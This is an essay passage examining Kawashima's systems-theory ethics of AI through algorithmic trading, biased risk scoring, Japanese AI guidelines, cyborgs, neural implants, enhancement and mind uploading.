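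The 14 seconds of frantic trading look like a small example of Luhmann's theory, since trades led to more trades and hardly anyone's holdings changed. They are harder to fit with Kawashima's view that machine signals regain their meaning only when a person interprets them. Nobody was interpreting these trades as they happened, so it is not obvious that they were already communications. Kawashima writes in the chapter that software is itself a kind of human description, so he could reply that an order placed by a program continues what people wrote. This reply seems the best way to keep the theory consistent, and it also makes it harder for a firm to deny responsibility for what its program does.

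Other theorists draw the boundary differently. The psychoanalyst Félix Guattari suggested that machines that look allopoietic on their own can become autopoietic when they work with people. Hansen builds on this and counts technical agents as members of temporary, mixed systems. By that definition, the trading programs would be more than material. Nishigaki finds the definition too vague and objects that it doesn't explain how the levels relate. He also sees no guarantee that such a larger system would choose its technology ethically. He writes that machines keep replacing human actions on the principle of economic efficiency.

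### Distorted autonomy and exclusion

Efficiency also usually decides whether a shop keeps its clerk. Kawashima warns that when AI takes part in social systems, it can produce a distorted autonomy that leads to some people being excluded. He adds that computers now do much of the observing of society, using location data, video cameras, search terms, purchases and clicks.

Together, these points suggest a feedback loop that Kawashima does not state explicitly. A program classifies people by their past records, and banks or employers act on the classification. People marked as bad risks get fewer loans and interviews, so their records get worse, and the next analysis seems to confirm the first. Communications continue to follow one another throughout, so nothing in the process itself reveals an error.

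Koering describes a case in which at least the first step went wrong. COMPAS is a US program that predicts how likely a person is to commit another crime, and a 2016 investigation found it biased against Black people. Koering blames the data rather than the algorithm. Drawing on the writer Cathy O'Neil, Koering adds that people often don't know that an algorithm has screened them, or never learn the reasons for its result.

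But calling the autonomy "distorted" requires a standard for what it should be like, and the theory of social systems does not contain one. An economy that shuts out a tenth of the population can keep producing payments indefinitely. Kawashima has to find the standard elsewhere, most obviously in the living person.

This makes sense of his claim that the ethics of the person and the ethics of society are distinct but depend on each other. The crash illustrates this. A firm that stopped trading when prices no longer made sense was acting prudently, and the regulators noted that a single withdrawal might hardly matter. But when many firms withdrew at once, buyers disappeared. Someone who judged only each firm's conduct would miss this problem, while looking only at the market might lead them to blame firms that had done nothing wrong. The two levels are still connected, because people write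 the market's rules, and those rules influence what a prudent firm does.

In his 2019 paper on "human orientation", Kawashima applied his theory to Japanese policy. He examined the treatment of fairness and human intervention in the draft AI Utilization Principles, published by the Conference toward AI Network Society, a body under the communications ministry. He argues that when a judgement affects human life, people must bear the ethical responsibility for it and not pass it on to the machine, because both those affected and those who decide are unique combinations of autopoietic systems. He also wants fairness to include efforts to prevent social exclusion, which he links to growing social instability.

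The conference issued the final text, the AI Utilization Guidelines, on 9 August 2019. An annex places the intervention of human judgement and cooperation among the parties involved under a principle of proper use. The government already had its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which the ministry's comparison of AI guidelines dates to March 2019. The economy ministry issued guidelines on AI governance in July 2021. Takuya Izumi, who led the work on them, said they were meant to help put AI principles into practice.

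In the crash, an automatic five-second pause seems to have done more good than the return to manual trading, which suggests that human intervention can't simply mean having a person at the controls. Kawashima's demand for human intervention still holds, because it concerns responsibility. People can decide beforehand when a machine has to stop, and they can answer for that decision.

### Who answers for a system that nobody controls

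Bart Chilton, a member of the futures commission, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit." People could still be answerable for their choices. The fund company chose its algorithm, and the regulators stated that anyone making a large trade must choose how much human judgement to involve. Market makers, the firms that commit to quoting prices at all times, had met this duty with placeholder offers at absurd prices, which is how a share could sell for a penny.

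After the crash, the exchanges also cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from those just before it. The securities commission approved a trial rule that stops trading in a share for five minutes if its price has moved by 10% in the previous five. Identifiable people control the rules under which programs trade, even though nobody controls share prices.

Strijbos (1998), in *Ethics and the Systemic Character of Modern Technology*, called for a "systems ethics" because technology was no longer a matter of objects controlled by individuals. Kawashima's plan for collective compensation where no one is clearly at fault meets part of that need. But compensation comes after the harm, and the new trading rules suggest that whoever connects the programs and sets their operating limits has a duty before harm occurs.

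It is harder to say whether the theory excuses exclusion. An employer could use its language to tell a dismissed clerk that she was only ever material for payments. This would be a misuse, since the description fits everyone who takes part in the economy, including the employer, and so can't be used to single out anyone as deserving dismissal. It also ignores her autonomy, because nobody else can live her life even if another clerk can do her job. Koering quotes von Foerster's warning against seeing people as "trivial" machines, his term for machines with a fixed, simple way of working: "Trivialization is a dangerous panacea when man applies it to himself."

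Both descriptions of a person are accurate, but that does not settle which should prevail when they conflict. Kawashima sides with the living person because she is unique. Her uniqueness explains why no replacement can make up for losing her, but not why society owes her a place or how much efficiency it should give up to keep one for her. The risk of social instability is another reason to include people, but a weak one, because it would not apply where the excluded were too few or too quiet to cause trouble.

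## Cyborgs, enhancement and the choices technology creates

A cyborg combines organism and machine in one body, unlike a shop clerk and the self-service till that replaces her. This makes it a harder case for a theory that distinguishes organisms from machines by whether they produce themselves. Kawashima evidently meant to address it. NII's *KAWASHIMA Shigeo*, the record of his funded research kept by Japan's National Institute of Informatics, lists "cyborg" and "enhancement" among his keywords, though neither word appears in the title of any of the 30 publications and talks listed there. The free samples of his book define the cyborg and discuss moving a mind into a computer, but they don't cover implants or prostheses. The following discussion of particular devices therefore applies his premises rather than reporting his conclusions.

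Kawashima traces the word "cyborg" to 1960, when Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined it for a hybrid of organism and machine. In *Cyborgs and Space*, Clynes and Kline (1960) argued that altering an astronaut's bodily functions to suit space would be more logical than taking an earthly environment along. They regarded a cabin full of artificial air as a dangerous stopgap. Any devices used to alter the body would have to work without the astronaut's attention, because the body's own automatic controls do. They therefore proposed "cyborg" specifically for an organism that has been extended with devices but still regulates itself, unconsciously, as one system. One of the first cyborgs was a 220-gram rat with an osmotic pump under its skin for continuous injections.

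A pacemaker meets this definition, but a prosthetic hand that its wearer moves deliberately does not. Later writers mostly dropped the condition. Muraoka (2012), in *An anatomy of healthcare and ‘cyborgization’*, would call a patient with artificial organs a cyborg but not a robot, because a robot is only a machine. Jun Otsuka (2006), in *拡張する身体* ("The Extending Body"), lists contact lenses along with artificial hearts as everyday mixtures of body and machine. The word became fashionable among theorists after a 1985 essay by the feminist Donna Haraway. Masahide Nishimura (2006) explains in *サイボーグ生命倫理* ("Cyborg Bioethics") that Haraway saw the cyborg as an ideal figure that broke down the opposition between nature and culture.

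The 1960 version is the most useful for testing Kawashima's argument because it rests on homeostasis, which he counts among the features that people share with refrigerators. A pump and a rat can work as one system because feedback works the same way in both, but this doesn't show that the pump is alive or that the rat has become less alive.

### Restoring and enhancing

Clynes and Kline were thinking of healthy astronauts, but most cyborgs so far have been patients. Otsuka defines cyborg technology as the use of engineered devices to replace or extend what a body can do, and people tend to judge replacing an ability differently from extending one. According to *Cyborg Mind*, a book on brain-computer interfaces, neural interfaces for therapy are generally considered ethically acceptable. Its example is a device that would let completely paralysed people use a computer by reading their brain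 activity.

The same device can restore a lost ability or enhance a healthy person. Research on brain-machine interfaces began with paralysed patients who could not communicate. By 2006, Otsuka notes, the American military was supporting it, reportedly in the hope of weapons that a person could operate by thought alone. Restoration differs from enhancement only by comparison with some normal human body, and Otsuka doubts that anyone can say what a normal body is.

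Twenty-odd thousand genes can't specify every connection among billions of neurons, so experience also helps shape the brain. If researchers cover one eye of a newborn monkey or kitten, the columns of visual cortex that serve that eye end up very small. A person's sense of what belongs to her body isn't fixed either. Otsuka describes experiments by Atsushi Iriki and colleagues on macaque neurons that respond both to a touch on the hand and to things seen near it. While the monkeys used a tool, these neurons also responded to things near the tool's tip. Since every generation of humans learns to use tools, Otsuka concludes that the natural human body is one that keeps extending and reorganising itself.

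Otsuka's answer works well against people who object to cyborgs as unnatural. Jun Matsuda, in *サイボーグ化の先にあるもの* ("What Lies Beyond Cyborgisation"), shows how often that objection recurs. For instance, couples who had nearly given up hope of a child welcomed in vitro fertilisation and surrogacy, while other people condemned both as contrary to human nature. But Otsuka's answer gives no reason to prefer one extension to another, since a brain that can absorb a useful tool can presumably absorb a harmful one too.

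In *Truly Human Enhancement*, the philosopher Agar defends moderate enhancements, which do not significantly exceed what is currently possible for human beings, and opposes radical ones, which greatly exceed it. However, each round of moderate improvements could change what is "currently" possible and so raise the limit for the next. The autopoiesis criterion does not separate acceptable enhancements from unacceptable ones, because the paralysed patient, the soldier and a radically enhanced athlete all go on producing themselves.

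### Options that nobody can hand back

The rule that Kawashima's introduction borrows from von Foerster, to act so as to increase the number of choices, seems to favour enhancement, since a person with an extra ability can leave it unused. Elementary decision theory supports the thought. Let *A* be a set of options and *u*(*a*) the value of option *a*. Adding an option *x* cannot lower the value of the best one available:

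max{*u*(*a*) : *a* ∈ *A* ∪ {*x*}} ≥ max{*u*(*a*) : *a* ∈ *A*}

Kawashima then shows the limits of the rule with a case that the introduction takes from the philosopher of technology Peter-Paul Verbeek. Now that doctors can examine a fetus with ultrasound and other techniques, parents have to decide whether to have the test. If it indicates a high probability of Down syndrome or spina bifida, they also have to decide what to do. Kawashima calls this an extremely harsh choice.

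The inequality depends on the old options remaining available when a new one is added, but the test removes one of them. Before it existed, parents could have a disabled child without having chosen anything. Once a clinic offers the test, parents who decline it have made a decision, and relatives or insurers may hold it against them. The new set of options therefore isn't guaranteed to be better than the old one, though it may be better for many parents, such as those who want time to prepare for a child who will need special care.

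The number of options is a poor measure of their value. A hospital that stocks ten nearly identical pacemakers offers a patient little more than one that stocks two. Some options also eliminate others. An irreversible operation, for example, adds one choice now but may remove many later. Von Foerster's rule doesn't specify what options are worth or whose to count, so anyone who applies it has to decide both.

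Hideo Kawamoto asks a related question in a foreword about advances in AI. When people adapt to technology that surpasses them, what options do they gain? If they ended up with fewer, they would be subordinate to something they had made. He sees almost no danger of this from information technology, because it gives people more and more occasions to take part, such as the games and music that occupy passengers on a morning train. But he distinguishes these conveniences from techniques that would develop human abilities. This distinction is useful for thinking about enhancement. A prosthetic arm that lets a woman lift her child adds only one thing she can do, but it may be worth more to her than access to many more songs.

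### Two implants

A pacemaker monitors the heart and sends an electrical pulse when a beat is late. It is allopoietic, because a factory makes it and a surgeon replaces it when the battery runs down. The patient remains an autopoietic system with a manufactured part inside her, even if her life depends on that part, because a system that produces itself can still depend on outside things such as oxygen.

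Her responsibility doesn't change either. If she drives carelessly, she is to blame, just as she would have been before the operation. The theory handles this case easily, but it doesn't address a worry Otsuka mentions about artificial hearts. A physiologist may see the heart as only a pump, but the patient saw it as her own and may wonder what happens to her personality once a device has replaced it.

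Froese (2014) reaches much the same conclusion from a related theory in *Bio-machine hybrid technology*, which considers brain implants, adaptive prostheses and robots with organic parts. Sociologists have argued over whether a person and a tool are symmetrical partners in action. Froese thinks they are not, because an organism continually brings about its own existence, and with it the range of things it can do, through metabolism and self-regulation. Most if not all present technology does not do this, so Froese classes it as an interface between people and the world rather than an agent. Froese therefore advises designers to stop trying to duplicate human agency in machines and instead build devices that people can incorporate into their bodies and that strengthen the agency they already have.

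A theory very close to Kawashima's ends in a recommendation to enhance people. The classification fits some cases poorly. "Interface" suits a prosthetic hand better than a pacemaker, which acts on the patient's heart and doesn't connect her to anything outside her body. A robot with living neurons is also hard to classify. The cells produce themselves and the robot doesn't, so its classification depends on which of them an observer picks out.

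Otsuka's survey illustrates what incorporating a device involves. In 1999 researchers put electrodes into the brains of rats that had learned to press a lever for water. They trained a neural network to work out the lever movements from the brain signals, then used the signals to control a robot arm. After a while the rats found that they could get water by moving the arm without pressing the lever. Paralysed patients learned to move a cursor in a similar way. At first they had to intend some other movement, such as moving the tongue, but with practice they could intend the cursor itself to move. The engineers fitted their program to the brain, and the brain then probably reorganised itself around the device, as one would expect of a system that works by its own rules.

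Suppose a patient with Parkinson's disease has an implant that records activity near its electrodes and adjusts its own stimulation in response. The implant is structured like a thermostat. It has machine autonomy, and engineers and doctors chose its target. The patient's cells keep producing themselves, so by the criterion she is as autonomous as the woman with the pacemaker.

That seems too hasty. If the stimulation made her reckless and she gambled away her savings, her family would want to know whether the gambling was her own doing. The view in chapter 4 that AI stays outside human psychology implies that the current only disturbs her neurons. But that would be true even if the stimulation had changed everything she cared about.

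The difficulty is that the concept of living autonomy combines producing oneself with determining how one works. In an ordinary organism, the two occur together. The implant doesn't change her self-production, but it adds a rule that somebody else chose. Her family could judge the gambling better by asking whether she could still respond to reasons against it, and whether she had agreed to the setting knowing what it might do.

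### Sending a person by telegraph

Mind uploading would remove the organism altogether. Chapter 2 quotes Wiener as writing that sending a telegram from one country to another is not fundamentally different from transmitting a living organism such as a human being, which is possible at least in theory. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec made a very similar claim, that a mind could travel as a computer program along communication channels, even between planets on a laser beam. Kurzweil has proposed a method, summarised in Katsuhiko Asami's *ポストヒューマニティの問題構成* ("The Problematic of Posthumanity"), in which tiny robots would explore a brain's activity and the structure they found would then be loaded into a machine.

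These journeys rest on an assumption that Kawashima describes: a person's essence is a pattern of information processing, and neither body nor hardware is part of it. Only signals make the trip, not cells or molecules. If the person who arrives is the one who left, then whatever makes her that person must be in the signals, and her body only carried it, as paper carries a letter. On this view, an ageing body is old hardware that its owner could throw away.

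A theorist of autopoiesis will object that a living thing is an activity, and that describing an activity doesn't carry it out. A program may calculate how a membrane keeps enzymes together without holding any enzymes together itself, and the chips it runs on are made in a factory. Such an upload does not produce itself, so it is allopoietic. In writing about AI and robots, Kawashima opposes giving legal personality to systems that do not produce themselves. By the same reasoning, an upload should not have it either.

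The objection works against Moravec's traveller, who ends up as a program, but it is weaker against Wiener's. If a receiving station used the message to build a living body, that body would make its own enzymes and membranes, so by the criterion it would be a living being. Whether it would be the same person is a separate question. If the original were still alive, her cells would go on renewing themselves at the sending station, which is a fair reason to call the new body a second organism. But this argument uses autopoiesis to decide whether someone is the same person over time, which is a bigger task than telling organisms from machines.

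Defenders of uploading can also point out that a living body replaces much of its material while its organisation lasts. Maturana and Varela defined living things by their organisation, so their followers already accept that a person can survive the loss of her original molecules. They differ from Moravec only in requiring that the organisation make its own parts. Someone who cares about her memories, plans and friendships may well ask why this requirement matters if the upload would have all of them. The only answer available in Kawashima's framework is Nishigaki's claim linking meaning to staying alive, which implies that the memories would mean nothing to the upload. A person who doubts that claim has little reason to reject uploading.

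### An implant at work

Few people will have to decide about uploading soon, but an employer might offer staff an implant that improves memory. Anyone who accepted it would remain an organism, so the autopoiesis criterion gives no grounds for objecting. It would also give no grounds if the implant leaked private memories or damaged the surrounding tissue within two years. Security tests and medical trials would have to detect those problems.

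*Cyborg Mind* quotes a remark that technology gives its users power over people who don't have it. At this company, promotions might go to the staff with better memories, and after a few years someone who refused the implant might lose her job. Everyone would formally have gained an option but, as with the prenatal test, lost an old one, which here is working with an ordinary memory on equal terms. Agar's limit would not prevent this, because a moderate improvement can be as unfair as a radical one if only some people get it. Von Foerster's rule is more useful, provided that it counts the choices of people who refuse as well as those of people who accept. It would then support a law against making the implant a condition of employment.

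Asami includes cyborg technology among the developments that have undermined the ideal of autonomy, the old hope that people can direct their own lives. Kawashima's living autonomy does not protect that ideal, because even a bacterium has it in full. An employee who must accept an implant to earn a living has it too. Whether she can refuse the implant and still earn a living depends on employers and lawmakers.
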